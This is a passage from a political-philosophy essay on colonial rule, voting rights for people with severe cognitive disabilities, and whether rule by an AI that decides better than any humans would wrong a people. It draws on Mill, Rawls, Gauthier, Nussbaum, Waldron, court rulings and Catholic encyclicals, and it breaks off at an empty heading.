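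Mill thought foreigners usually governed badly. They had to learn slowly what local people knew almost by instinct, they depended on informants they could not judge, and they tended to trust whoever flattered them. Settlers treated Indians with contempt and could complain to friends in Britain, whereas most Indians had nobody there to speak for them. Mill wrote that "responsibility to the governed is the greatest of all securities for good government", and that responsibility to some other public is as likely to do harm as good. He still wanted an independent body of specialists to govern Indians without answering to them, and he regretted that Parliament had abolished the one he used to work for.

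Mill's defence of colonial despotism fits badly with his own principles. If people learn to govern by taking part, a despotism meant to prepare them for self-government denies them the practice they need. He had made almost the same point about Europe, arguing that even an all-seeing despot of superhuman energy, who made good laws and appointed honest officials, would make his subjects passive, because few people trouble to think about matters they cannot influence. In a civilised country, he thought, a good despot does more damage than a bad one, since people keep the spirit to resist a bad one. He exempted societies he considered less advanced because he thought they first had to acquire habits that freedom requires. But Indians could also have acquired such habits by running villages, courts and councils.

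Mill's example of the shared business raises a further problem for his defence of British rule in India. He held that a person may follow his own opinion in matters that concern only himself, even if someone else is wiser. Most of India's internal affairs concerned Indians and not the people of Britain, so if the same rule applied to peoples, Britain's greater wisdom would have given it no authority over those affairs. Mill could answer, as he did in *On Liberty* (1859), that his rule was meant for mature people, but then his whole defence would depend on whether Indians were in fact like children.

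India's later history suggests that they were not. In the 1951 census, four years after independence, only about 18% of Indians could read and write, so Mill's literacy test would have excluded most of the electorate. The country held its first general election under universal suffrage that winter. It has held competitive elections ever since, except during emergency rule between 1975 and 1977, and governments that lost have left office. India did inherit courts, a civil service and some experience of provincial elections from the colonial period, so British rule may have taught it something about self-government. But India's success counts heavily against the claim that a people must be able to read before it can govern itself.

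### From the mandates to Resolution 1514

After the First World War, the victors divided up Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire, governing them as mandates instead of annexing them outright. The Covenant of the League of Nations, the international body founded after the war, entrusted these territories to "advanced nations" because their peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves". It called the well-being and development of these peoples "a sacred trust of civilisation", which is close to Mill's idea of colonial rule. The mandates added some outside supervision, since the governing countries had to report each year to a commission in Geneva.

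The people being governed had little influence over who ruled them or when that rule would end. In 1919 an American commission toured Syria and found that most of the people it heard from wanted independence and that opposition to French rule was strong. France received the mandate anyway and took Damascus by force in 1920. A ruling country also had an interest in finding that its subjects still needed its help.

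The United Nations' *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (Resolution 1514) rejected this reasoning. It states that all peoples have a right to self-determination and that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Forty-three African and Asian countries sponsored it, and the General Assembly adopted it on 14 December 1960 by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including Britain, France and the United States.

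A "pretext" is a false reason, so a colonial power might claim that the resolution condemned only dishonest appeals to preparedness and that its own concern was sincere. That reading is hard to reconcile with the word "never", or with a right that belongs to all peoples, prepared or not. A more natural reading is that a people's right to govern itself does not depend on its readiness.

The resolution does not explain why this should be so, and some of its supporters had mixed motives. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader who first asked the Assembly to discuss the subject, had sent tanks into Hungary four years earlier to put down a revolt. His hypocrisy is a reason to distrust him, but it has no bearing on whether colonised peoples had the right he claimed for them.

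### What was wrong with benevolent colonial rule

Colonial governments killed people, took their land, forced them to work and treated them as racially inferior. These wrongs are enough to condemn colonialism as it actually was. Philosophers have asked whether colonial rule would still have been wrong in any way without them.

Lea Ypi, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), argues that colonial rule would be wrong even if it governed well. As van Wietmarschen (2018) summarises her view in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism*, the distinctive wrong was a failure to offer the colonised equal and reciprocal terms of political association. A colonial government that built good hospitals would still have done wrong if it had set the terms of its relationship with the colonised by itself. Ypi says that this account does not depend on nationalism or on rights over territory. It can therefore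 appeal to people who doubt that every culture should have a state.

Anna Stilz argues that people who live under political institutions have an interest in being "makers" of those institutions as well as "takers" of their benefits. A good foreign ruler could provide what they want as takers, such as safe streets and fair courts. But as makers, they also want to be able to regard the institutions as partly their own work, which they cannot do if a foreign power imposes them.

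Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz give a different argument in *National Self-Determination* (1990). They begin with groups, such as nations, whose culture shapes much of their members' lives. Their members' well-being depends partly on whether the group prospers and has self-respect. Political independence may help protect both, and Margalit and Raz argue that members are usually the best judges of whether their group needs it. On this account, self-determination is valuable mainly for what it does for people.

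Agrawal and Buchanan (2025), in *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, argue that the fundamental wrong was to treat the colonised as incapable of managing their own affairs, like minors or mentally incompetent adults, and that this made the other wrongs easier to commit. *What's (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, a reply to Agrawal and Buchanan, objects that Ypi and Stilz were asking a different question, which is what makes colonialism wrong in itself. The two questions can have different answers, because a country that conquered its neighbours for their copper would wrong them even if it considered them perfectly capable.

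Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), doubts that colonialism involves any special wrong of this kind. She argues that it is unclear who suffers it. If individuals do, because they have no equal say, then the subjects of a native king have the same complaint, and the wrong is not specific to colonialism. If the group does, then we need an explanation of why the group has a claim of its own, especially if its previous rulers had never consulted its members either. Moore (2016) classifies Valentini as holding that colonialism was only contingently unjust, meaning that its injustice depended on what particular colonisers did.

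Valentini's argument challenges the idea that a people can be wronged when none of its members has less power than anyone else. It doesn't justify unelected rule, since individuals might have a strong complaint about such rule whoever the ruler is. Mill, however, discussed a case in which a people might have a complaint even though its members have equal power. Some of his contemporaries wanted Canada, Australia and other settler colonies to send representatives to a common parliament, which would have given everyone represented there a fair share of power. Mill objected that no Englishman would want his fate to depend on an assembly in which people from overseas held two-thirds of the seats. That Englishman's vote would have been equal to anyone else's, so his complaint could only be that the English no longer governed themselves. Mill thought this complaint by the English was obviously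 reasonable.

### If the superiority were real

European rulers greatly exaggerated their superiority and profited from others' belief in it. This is an easy reply to Mill, but it leaves open what we should say about a ruler who really did govern better. British Hong Kong in the early 1980s is fairly close to such a case. An anti-corruption commission set up in 1974 had made the colony's government much cleaner, and its people were far richer than those across the border in China. But Hong Kong's residents could not directly elect any members of the legislature until 1991.

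The objection that the ruler's superiority is a lie fails if the superiority is real. A weaker objection still applies, because a ruler who benefits from being thought superior should not decide whether that is true. The League of Nations mandates had this fault, but an honest ruler could avoid it by letting someone else judge.

Mill's complaint that foreigners lack local knowledge also fails, since a truly superior ruler would have that knowledge. Much of Margalit and Raz's argument fails too, because a nation's members would no longer be the best judges of whether independence would help it flourish if outsiders could judge this better. The argument still has some force where the members have yet to decide what they want their nation to become, because there may be no answer for an outsider to know until they choose.

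A ruler who knows how to govern well may not want to, so greater knowledge alone does not remove the need for rulers to answer to the governed. A ruler who was also perfectly benevolent would be much less dangerous, but people would need assurance that the benevolence would last. Mill wrote that the subjects of an indulgent despot would always know that they held their liberty "on sufferance". Britain had governed Hong Kong fairly competently for decades, but this gave residents no right to decide who would govern them next. In 1984 Britain agreed to transfer Hong Kong to China in 1997, without holding a referendum there. Residents could not rely on Resolution 1514, because the United Nations had removed Hong Kong from its list of colonies in 1972 at China's request.

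Estlund's worry about hidden bias depends on how good the evidence is. People may reasonably suspect a ruler whose superiority is real but hard to verify. But Brennan argues that no reasonable person could object to an exam if indisputable evidence showed that it picked out the competent. The same could be said of a ruler. Estlund himself asks why, if the better-qualified would make much more just decisions, everyone should give those up to satisfy people whose doubts are reasonable but mistaken.

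Estlund's question about who made the expert boss holds up much better, because he grants from the start that the expert knows more. He does allow an exception. Parents may overrule a small child, and he thinks a large enough gap in competence might likewise limit the right to an equal say. But the gap alone is probably not enough, since we may not take over a reasonably competent adult's decisions just because somebody else is more competent. The person must also fall below some threshold of competence, which does not depend on how competent the ruler is.

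Agrawal and Buchanan's objection still holds for the same reason. A people can be capable of governing itself even if others would govern it better, but colonial rulers routinely treated the claim that they would govern better as proof that the people they ruled could not govern themselves. Brennan's competence principle likewise disqualifies people for being bad at governing, not because someone else would be better at it.

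One could argue that the threshold for competence should rise as better government becomes available. A doctor who refuses to use a cheap, reliable scan today may be negligent, although nobody could have blamed a doctor for doing without one in 1920. By this reasoning, a people could become incompetent merely because something better had come along. But the doctor can correct her negligence by ordering the scan, without giving up her practice to whoever reads scans best. Similarly, a people that ignored excellent advice might be governing negligently, but it could correct this by taking the advice while keeping the power to decide.

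Mill's argument that taking part in government educates people also still applies, because he assumed for the sake of argument that the despot governed superbly. It has less force when the stakes are high. If self-government led to thousands of children's deaths each year, their parents' civic education would be a poor reason to accept those deaths. People might also learn much of the same by running unions, clubs and town councils under a ruler they could not remove, although they would practise only on questions the ruler left to them.

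Ypi's and Stilz's objections apply even if the colonisers govern better than the colonised would. A more competent ruler can still impose terms on people without their agreement, and those people would still have had no part in making the institutions they live under. But the more competent the ruler, the more people give up in quality of government by refusing that rule. Estlund raises this problem for every defence of political equality, including his own, and thinks it implausible that equality should take priority however disastrous the results. He thinks democrats have to answer the challenge, but he does not claim that it is unanswerable.

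Even a very large gap in competence may justify only temporary power. A doctor may operate on an unconscious stranger to save his life, but this does not make her his guardian after he wakes up. Mill likewise accepted temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, provided that the dictator used all his power to remove the obstacles to the people's freedom. If a foreign administration could end a famine that the local government could not, its competence might justify control of the food supply until the famine was over. It would not justify writing the country's constitution, and the people would need some way to make the administration leave.

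## The vote for people with severe cognitive disabilities

Someone with a severe cognitive disability may never hold a job or pass a test of political knowledge, so her claim to vote can't depend on being useful in either way. If she has a claim anyway, it must rest on something else, and AI could not deprive other people of that basis by outperforming them. Two well-known theories imply that she has no claim, because they hold that justice does not cover people who can neither benefit nor threaten others.

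### Hume's powerless creatures and Gauthier's bargain

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argued that usefulness to the public is the only origin of justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property and promises. He tested this by imagining situations in which rules about property and promises would do no good. In one, nature gives everyone all they could want, so nobody needs to own anything.

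Hume also imagined that we live among creatures who can reason but are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us suffer for mistreating them. He thought that our humanity should lead us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. In *Hume on Resentment* (1980), Annette Baier points out that these creatures can obey orders and resent their inferior status, although they have no part in the conventions that create rights. If they understand and resent what their masters take from them, it is hard to believe that they suffer no injustice merely because the masters have nothing to fear.

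Hume thought that people do stand in this relation to animals. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had "tempted us to imagine" the same relation with them, and to abandon both justice and humanity. His wording suggests that he thought the Europeans were wrong. But if their only mistake was about how weak the Indians were, the Indians' claim to justice depended on their ability to fight back. He also explained women's rights by their influence over men. Men acting together were strong enough to keep women in something like slavery, he wrote, but women could usually break up the alliance by charming its members.

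David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* gives a more exact version of the theory. Each bargainer compares what she could get alone with what she could get by cooperating. If Ann could produce 10 alone, Bill could produce 20, and together they could produce 50, cooperation gains them 20. Each could claim at most the whole gain. Gauthier's rule makes the largest proportional concession as small as possible, so each gives up half of the gain, and Ann gets 20 and Bill gets 30.

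Carol can produce nothing and needs 5 to live. If she joins Ann and Bill, the total is still 50, so they would have to support her out of what they already had. They may do so because they love her, but they have no reason to bargain with her. Gauthier accepted this result. He wrote that people born with severe disabilities, like animals, "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

A defender can soften the result in two ways. Ann and Bill might agree to support anyone who becomes disabled, since it could happen to them, but that reason would not extend to someone disabled from birth. Or Carol's parents might refuse to cooperate unless she is protected, though she would then be safe only while her parents were alive and others needed their cooperation.

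### Why the same reasoning would exclude everyone

Carol's exclusion does not depend on anything peculiar to disability. The argument runs as follows:

1. Justice binds the strong only towards those who can benefit them by cooperating or hurt them by resisting.
2. Carol can do neither, so the strong owe her no justice.
3. Beside a sufficiently powerful AI system, every human being could do neither.
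4. The system would therefore owe no human being justice. If the system were only a tool, the same would be true of its owners in relation to everybody else.

Anyone who accepts the first two steps but wants to avoid the last has to dispute the third. Economics provides a good reason to do so, because people can gain from trading with someone who is better at everything. Suppose a machine can cook 100 meals or build 10 chairs in an hour, while a person can cook 2 meals or build 1 chair. For each chair built, the machine's owner gives up 10 meals and the person gives up 2. If the person sells the owner a chair for 5 meals, both are better off.

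This works only if the owner cannot gain more by replacing the person. If the land and power that keep her alive for an hour could run a fifth of another machine, they would produce 2 chairs instead of 1. The owner would then gain more by taking her land than by trading with her. Gauthier forbids people from bringing to the bargain anything they gained by making others worse off. But he defends this rule by arguing that people who want willing partners have reason to accept it, and the owner no longer wants a partner.

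Hume imagined an extreme case in which each person could survive and reproduce alone. He concluded that such a being would be incapable of justice, since restraint towards others would bring him no benefit. Someone who owned an automated economy and an automated army would be in nearly the same position.

People might avoid this by bargaining while AI systems still need them. Gauthier argued that it can be rational for someone to keep an agreement even when breaking it would benefit them, because others will only make agreements with people whose dispositions they can trust. An AI system whose dispositions people could inspect, or its owners, might therefore make a binding agreement before the balance of power changed. This is the most hopeful version of the theory for humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help Carol, who was never in a position to bargain.

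Most people think that a nurse who steals from a patient with a severe disability wrongs the patient, even if no one will ever retaliate. If they are right, the argument's first step is false, though it may still be a good guide to when powerful people will in fact respect others. One could instead accept the whole argument and hope for gentle treatment.

### Rawls's fully cooperating members

In Rawls's theory, justice does not depend on bargaining strength, because the people choosing its principles do not know their own positions. But he assumed they were choosing for citizens who cooperate fully in society over a complete life. He set aside disabilities severe enough to prevent this, intending to deal with them later, and came to doubt that his theory could.

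Rawls described citizens as having two moral powers. One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which lets people understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is a capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. In *A Theory of Justice* he said that having these powers to a minimum degree was sufficient for equal justice and left open whether it was necessary. He went further in *Political Liberalism* (1993), which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) quote in *Artificial Persons* as making the two powers a "necessary and sufficient condition" for counting as a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice. They think future AI systems could meet this condition.

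On this view, people whose work had lost its value would keep their standing, because losing a job does not remove either power. Rawls's remark that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and have no claim to public funds was about the income, not the votes, of people who choose leisure when they could work. Carol is in a worse position than the surfers, because she may lack the powers.

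In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum objected that Rawls had treated two questions as one: who chooses the principles of justice, and whom the principles are for. Carol may be unable to help design a constitution, but the designers can still count her among the people to whom they owe justice. Nussbaum thought social contract theorists had merged the two questions because they pictured society as an arrangement among rough equals for mutual benefit. She proposed instead that every citizen is owed a minimum level of certain capabilities, including the ability to take part in political choices. She later proposed that guardians should vote on behalf of people who could not vote even with help.

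Eva Feder Kittay's criticism in *Love's Labor* (1999) drew on her life with her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities and depends on others for almost everything. Kittay argued that nobody is a fully cooperating member of society over a complete life, since everyone begins as a helpless infant and many people end up needing care again. A theory that treats independence as normal therefore misdescribes everyone. It also leaves out carers, who cannot compete for jobs on equal terms because they put somebody else's needs first.

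Rawls could defend starting his idealised theory with the simpler case, as a physicist may start with a frictionless surface, if he could add disability later without changing the theory. But if full membership requires the two powers, people who lack them remain excluded whatever he adds. Kittay's criticism makes a strong case that society owes dependent people care and owes their carers support. It is a weaker argument for giving dependent people a share in power, because a person can receive excellent care without having any say in how the country is run.

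### Guardianship and the vote in Hungary

The law has gone further than most of these theories. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have the same legal capacity as others, which is the power to make decisions that the law will respect. States must give them the support they need to use it. Article 29 guarantees their right to vote and to stand for election. It requires states to make voting accessible and, where necessary, to let disabled voters choose someone to help them.

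Alajos Kiss, a Hungarian with manic depression, came under partial guardianship in 2005. Hungary's constitution barred everyone under guardianship from voting, so he could not vote in the 2006 election. In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Hungary had violated his right to free elections. The Court accepted that a state may try to restrict voting to citizens who can assess the consequences of their decisions. It objected that Hungary had removed Kiss's vote automatically, without any judge considering whether he could assess those consequences. It added that courts should examine such restrictions strictly, because people with mental disabilities have suffered so much discrimination.

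Zsolt Bujdosó and five other Hungarians with intellectual disabilities took a similar complaint to the UN committee that monitors the convention. Hungary then replaced its automatic ban with a rule that judges would decide case by case whether a person under guardianship should lose the vote. In *Bujdosó v. Hungary* (2013), the committee found that the new rule also violated the convention, although it seemed to meet the European Court's objection. The committee held that Article 29 allows no exception for any group of disabled people, and that taking away a person's vote because of a disability is discrimination even after an individual assessment.

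### Where the UN committee and the European Court disagree

In 2021 the European Court twice confirmed that it would accept some limits on the right to vote. In one case, *Strøbye and Rosenlind v. Denmark*, two men had lost the vote when Danish courts removed their legal capacity. The Court found no violation because Danish courts had considered each man individually, parliament had debated the rule carefully, and the rule affected only about 0.05% of people of voting age. Denmark has since let courts limit a person's control over money without taking away their vote.

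*Caamaño Valle v. Spain* concerned a young woman with an intellectual disability. When she turned 18, her mother asked a court to put her under guardianship but let her keep the vote. The judge examined her and took away her right to vote, finding that she knew little about politics and that others could easily influence her. The European Court again found no violation, with one judge dissenting. Spain had already changed its law in 2018, restoring the vote to her and about 100,000 other people.

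The Court therefore allows states to make the ability to form political judgements a condition of voting, if a judge properly assesses each person affected, but the committee rejects any such condition. European governments can comply with the Court and still break the convention as the committee reads it. The Court's judgments legally bind the states involved, while the committee's views do not.

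The committee has the better argument about equal treatment. Many voters without disabilities know little about politics and follow a husband or a newspaper, and no judge examines them. Brennan's competence principle, which condemns rule by incompetent voters, would at least lead to an exam for everybody. A state that rejects such an exam as insulting or open to abuse needs to explain why it is acceptable for a small group that has already suffered much of both. The Spanish judge's worry about influence resembles Maximilian Petty's argument at Putney for excluding servants. Article 29 offers a better remedy than exclusion, since a voter who can choose her own helper and vote in secret is harder to control.

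The Court's view is more plausible for someone who cannot understand that an election is taking place, because a vote in her name would really be somebody else's. But a state can prevent this without declaring her unfit. Britain abolished its common-law rule on mental incapacity and voting in 2006, and the Mental Capacity Act 2005 forbids anyone to decide another person's vote. Someone who cannot form a choice will not vote, but she keeps the right to do so if she ever can. This seems fairer than Nussbaum's proposal, because a guardian who voted for her would in practice have two votes.

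Having a guardian is also an unreliable sign of whether someone can make a choice. In 2019 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a rule that denied the vote to people who had a court-appointed guardian for all their affairs. Someone whose relatives could manage her affairs might not need such a guardian, so two people with the same disability could have different voting rights. The court still thought a legislature could exclude people who cannot take part in political communication, so its position is closer to that of the European Court of Human Rights than to that of the UN committee.

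### Dignity and the threshold

The UN convention repeatedly appeals to dignity. Rawls's idea of a range property is the best-known attempt to explain how people with unequal abilities could have equal worth. In his example, a point near the edge of a circle is as much inside it as the centre is.

Suppose, artificially, that one score measured Rawls's two moral powers, and that equal status required a score of at least 20. A shop assistant scores 25, a judge 90 and an AI system 10,000. If status were proportional to the score, the AI would have 400 times the status of the shop assistant. If status is a range property, everyone who scores at least 20 has the same status, so the arrival of the AI doesn't change the status of the shop assistant or the judge. But Carol, who has a severe cognitive disability, scores 12, so this account of equality leaves her out.

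Richard Arneson asks why the threshold should matter so much. The tiny difference between 19 and 20 decides whether someone has equal status, while the enormous difference between 90 and 10,000 has no effect on it. We could set the threshold anywhere. If we set it at 20 only because most human beings then meet it, we have assumed the equality we were trying to explain.

Jeremy Waldron defends basic equality in *One Another's Equals* (2017) by pointing out that range properties often have a purpose. Hoboken is at the edge of New Jersey and Princeton is well inside it, but they are equally in the state, which matters because its laws apply to both. Similarly, anyone who can reason about how to live, act morally and love other people has a life of her own to lead. That may be reason enough to treat her as an equal, however well she does these things. Waldron's answer helps explain why a threshold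 might be important, though not precisely where it should be.

Waldron does not want to exclude people with profound disabilities. He suggests seeing them as human beings whose potential for these capacities has been blocked by illness or injury. This description fits someone who suffered brain damage at birth better than someone whose genes never gave her that potential. It also describes people with profound disabilities mainly by what they lack, whereas Kittay stresses what her daughter has, including a capacity for joy and affection.

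Ian Carter gives a different reason for ignoring differences above the threshold. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), he argues that respecting people means treating them as opaque. Once someone has the minimum capacities of an agent, we should refrain from measuring how well she reasons. A doctor may measure a patient's memory to treat her, but a government that ranked its citizens by intelligence to decide their basic rights would fail to respect them, even if the ranking were accurate.

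Carter's argument works well against weighting votes by comparing each voter's judgement with a machine's. It works less well against the claim that AI judges better than all humans, since someone could make that claim without testing any particular citizen. The argument also raises a problem about disability, because a government can find out whether someone meets the minimum only by examining her capacities. People near the minimum would therefore face the same examination that Carter rules out for others as disrespectful. The UN committee avoids this problem by allowing no examination of any disabled voter, but that means giving up the minimum.

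### Beings far above the threshold

A range property protects people from an AI system with far greater abilities only if there is no second, higher threshold that people fall below. Most people think humans have a higher moral status than mice because humans have greater mental capacities. Jeff McMahan asks why the same reasoning should stop with us. If some being surpassed us in the relevant capacities as much as we surpass mice, it might deserve a higher status than ours. It would be suspiciously convenient if the highest status began just below ordinary human ability.

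In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan replies that people differ from animals in kind. A person can give and respond to reasons and be accountable for what she does. A being that did these things much better would be a better reasoner, but it is hard to say what new kind of claim it would have. When we meet someone far more intelligent than we are, we do not conclude that others may sacrifice our lives more readily than hers.

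Buchanan's reply is persuasive for the capacities we can describe, but McMahan can answer that a mouse could not describe our capacities. We may likewise be unable to imagine what a higher status would rest on. That possibility gives us no reason to grant a particular AI system higher status now, since nobody could say why it deserved that status. Its intelligence would not be enough, because we already decline to rank people by intelligence.

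Buchanan sees a different danger, that people could keep equal moral status and still lose rights. A society of enhanced people might require so much competence for legal rights that ordinary adults fell short and had the legal position that children have today. An economy and a legal system designed around AI could have the same effect if contracts and laws became too complicated for anyone to understand unaided. People with cognitive disabilities already live in a society that other people designed to suit themselves, and the convention's usual remedy is to require support rather than reduce their rights.

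### Catholic teaching on worth and work

In religious accounts, dignity does not depend on a minimum level of ability. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter of Catholic teaching, on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on workers and industrial capitalism (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The date connects AI with a long series of papal writings on work and power.

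In Catholic teaching, people do not have to earn their worth. *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that the Vatican published in January 2025, states that a person's worth does not depend on skills, cognitive achievements or success, because it comes from being created in the image of God. In *Laborem exercens* (1981), John Paul II had applied this idea to work, holding that work has value above all because a person does it. By that reasoning, a machine that makes better chairs does not reduce a carpenter's worth. He also wrote that admitting only "fully functional" people to the life of the community would be discrimination by the strong against the weak.

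The same tradition has criticised concentrated economic power. *Rerum novarum* complained that a few very rich men had put the labouring poor under a yoke little better than slavery, and it defended workers' associations. *Antiqua et nova* raised a similar concern about a few powerful companies controlling the main uses of AI. The teaching on democracy has changed. In 1881 Leo XIII held that people who choose their ruler select the person but do not confer the right to rule, which comes from God. In 1991 John Paul II praised democracy in *Centesimus annus* because it lets citizens take part in political choices, hold their rulers to account and replace them peacefully.

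A reader who does not believe in God loses the tradition's explanation of why all human beings have equal worth. She can still accept its criticism that theories tying worth to performance have trouble including Carol, since this is true whether or not God exists. She can also accept that an economy exists for people and that its output does not measure their worth. To explain why people matter, she might turn to Bernard Williams, who argued that being human can matter to us without mattering to the universe, much as a family's members matter to one another. But his view gives people no argument that an AI system would have to accept, because the system could be loyal to its own kind.

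### Children have dignity but no vote

For centuries the Church taught that all people have equal worth without concluding that they should all have a vote. These positions were consistent, because equal worth might entitle people only to protection. Children are the usual example. A six-year-old has as much dignity as her mother, and a government that let her starve would seriously wrong her, but few people think it wrongs her by not letting her vote.

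But everyone goes without the vote as a child, whereas a disabled woman who is denied it at 18 may never get it, and her peers can see that the state has judged her inferior. The example of children therefore shows that dignity can be compatible with having no vote for a time, but it gives much weaker support to excluding an adult for life.

Some people think children are a bad example because they should have a say. The political scientist David Runciman has proposed giving the vote to children from the age of six. While Hungary was drafting the constitution that changed its guardianship rule, its governing party considered giving mothers extra votes on behalf of their children, then dropped the idea. Runciman's proposal would give power to children themselves, whereas the Hungarian one would have given it to their mothers, who might not have used it as the children wanted.

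Waldron connects dignity to power more directly. In a 1998 essay, he argued that seeing people as having rights means seeing them as able to think responsibly about others' interests as well as their own. It would then be insulting to recognise their rights but refuse them any part in deciding what those rights are. This argument gives ordinary adults a claim to share in power even if a machine would reason better, because it requires only that they can reason about rights. It is weaker for someone with a profound disability, who may lack that ability.

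The better argument for letting a person with a severe cognitive disability vote is that excluding her publicly marks her as someone who does not count and makes it easier for politicians to ignore people who live in institutions. Including people like her carries little risk, because a few thousand extra votes that are no worse informed than many others will almost never change who governs.

Her case is convincing partly because giving people with severe cognitive disabilities the vote does little harm. Keeping humans as a whole in power could do much more, since refusing a far better ruler might lead to many deaths, including those of people with disabilities. Equal dignity would forbid that ruler to treat anyone as worthless, but it does not settle how much harm people may accept in order to govern themselves.

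## An AI that would govern better than any people

Every human ruler who claimed to know best also had his own interests and made mistakes, which gave people an easy reason to refuse him. Philosophers have imagined an AI without these faults to find out whether people would have any other reason to refuse. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, defines such "AI epistocracy" as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, alone or together.

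Suppose also that the AI has no interests of its own, such as money or praise, and does not favour the company that built it. It never tires, takes bribes, forgets evidence or judges people by their accent. It makes the laws, and officials enforce them. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* describes a similar ruler, an "algocrat", that has read everything ever digitised. The algocrat considers what citizens want, but overrides them when it judges that justice or the common good requires it.

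Such an AI is only more likely than people to be right, so it could still be wrong sometimes. Citizens may not know how good it is, and they may or may not be able to remove it. Several arguments about AI rule depend on these details.

In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, Innerarity (2024) argues that no AI could govern better than people. He says that people and machines decide in very different ways and that people are best at the strictly political part of politics, so better data and faster computers would not let AI take it over. He may be right about votes that partly settle a society's aims, but he is less convincing about questions such as how to stop an epidemic. And if people kept power only because no machine could do the job, their claim to it would last only until one could.

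### Objections that do not apply to a perfect ruler

Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI rule. Many of them are predictions of bad results, which *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), a paper on who should choose the values of AI systems, calls instrumental objections. It contrasts them with objections to domination or to imposing values on people, which would apply even if the results were good. Instrumental objections fail against an AI that is assumed to decide better than anyone. Lechterman concludes that people who value democracy only for its results would have a moral obligation to hand power to such an AI. Arandjelović already argues that we should look for ways to use AI to replace democratic systems with better alternatives.

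Estlund's worry that people who passed a voting exam might share a hidden bias fails as an objection to this AI, because the AI has no prejudices. Philosophers already disagree about how good the objection is. Brennan argues that some human epistocracies escape it (*Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed*), and Gibbons argues that the reasoning behind it would count against democracy too (*Are there demographic objections to democracy*). Vandamme's objection that unaccountable rulers have less reason to be impartial also fails, because an AI with no interests is impartial anyway.

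AI rule also avoids the insult that many people see in an exam or in Mill's extra votes, because it does not sort citizens into better and worse judges. Since no citizen would have a vote, a labourer could not complain that his employer had eight.

Estlund also argued that power needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people might reject rule by a machine. Mulligan replies that this standard would rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. If he is right, the standard gives us no reason to prefer democracy to the AI. Estlund's expert/boss objection still stands, but only against the AI's claim to rule.

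### Whether a people would lose its moral achievements

Donahue thinks epistocracy still has a fundamental flaw, because no form of it gives a people enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. His objection concerns the people as a whole rather than its individual members. A woman living under AI rule could still be brave or raise her children well, but her country could not end an injustice if the AI had already done so.

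In 1985, for example, Swiss voters approved a marriage law that made husbands and wives legal equals. Under the old law the husband was the head of the family, and his wife needed his permission to take a job. A perfect AI would have changed the law decades earlier. Swiss wives would have been better off, but the Swiss people would have had no part in the reform.

The example also shows how much harm can precede such an achievement. The Swiss could take credit for ending this injustice only because they had kept it in place for so long, while wives suffered under it. It would be hard to tell a woman whose husband had made her turn down a job in 1960 that her country needed time to improve itself. Donahue's objection is more attractive for achievements that don't require a people to have done wrong first, such as taking in refugees from a war that others started.

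A defender of AI rule could reply that choosing the AI would itself be a moral achievement. A people that gave up power because it cared more about justice than about getting its own way would have done something admirable. But it could do this only once, and later generations would deserve no credit for the AI's laws, since they would have had no part in making them.

Those grandchildren would have a better claim to credit if they could dismiss the AI and repeatedly voted to keep it. How much credit they deserved would depend on how hard that choice was. They would deserve little if the AI only made their lives easier. But if it taxed them heavily to help poorer countries, and they voted every four years to keep it even though they could have had the money back, most of us would call that a moral achievement.

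Even so, these voters would be like a rich woman who gives her fortune to a charity and lets its staff decide whom to help. She is generous, but she has not worked out what the world needs. The reply also works only if people can really dismiss the AI, which means they still hold some power. Donahue's objection is therefore strong against permanent AI rule but weaker against an AI that people could remove.

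### Laws that nobody had a part in making

Lechterman describes a related argument from some philosophers that if the laws did not come from our own agency, we would reasonably feel alienated from the world they created, even if they served our interests. Stilz similarly argues that colonised people wanted to be makers of their institutions. Lechterman thinks it is unclear how much this alienation matters, since many people might accept some of it in return for much less injustice.

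It is also unclear how far citizens of a democracy see its laws as their own work. Someone who has voted for the losing side all her life may already feel quite alienated. But she can stand for office or try to change her neighbours' minds, and sometimes this works. Under the AI she could still send in her opinions, but it could govern without her agreement or anyone else's.

John Tasioulas writes in *The classical key to the AI revolution*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, that democracy affirms the dignity of citizens by letting them take part in governing as free and equal people. He also complains that people who recommend AI consider only its results and neglect how it reaches them. The AI system Lex Machina can predict the outcomes of American patent cases as accurately as a top patent lawyer, but it relies on facts such as the names of the lawyers and the amount of money at stake. It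 would make a bad judge because it would reach the right verdicts for the wrong reasons.

Tasioulas adds that nobody could hold an AI judge personally accountable, and that a merciful sentence would mean less from a machine that felt no sympathy. The complaint about reasons does not apply to an AI that decides for good reasons. Accountability matters less if the judge never abuses its power. Sympathy has some value, but a man wrongly jailed for ten years by a sympathetic judge would probably have preferred a machine that reached the right verdict.

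### Whether a machine can be anyone's superior

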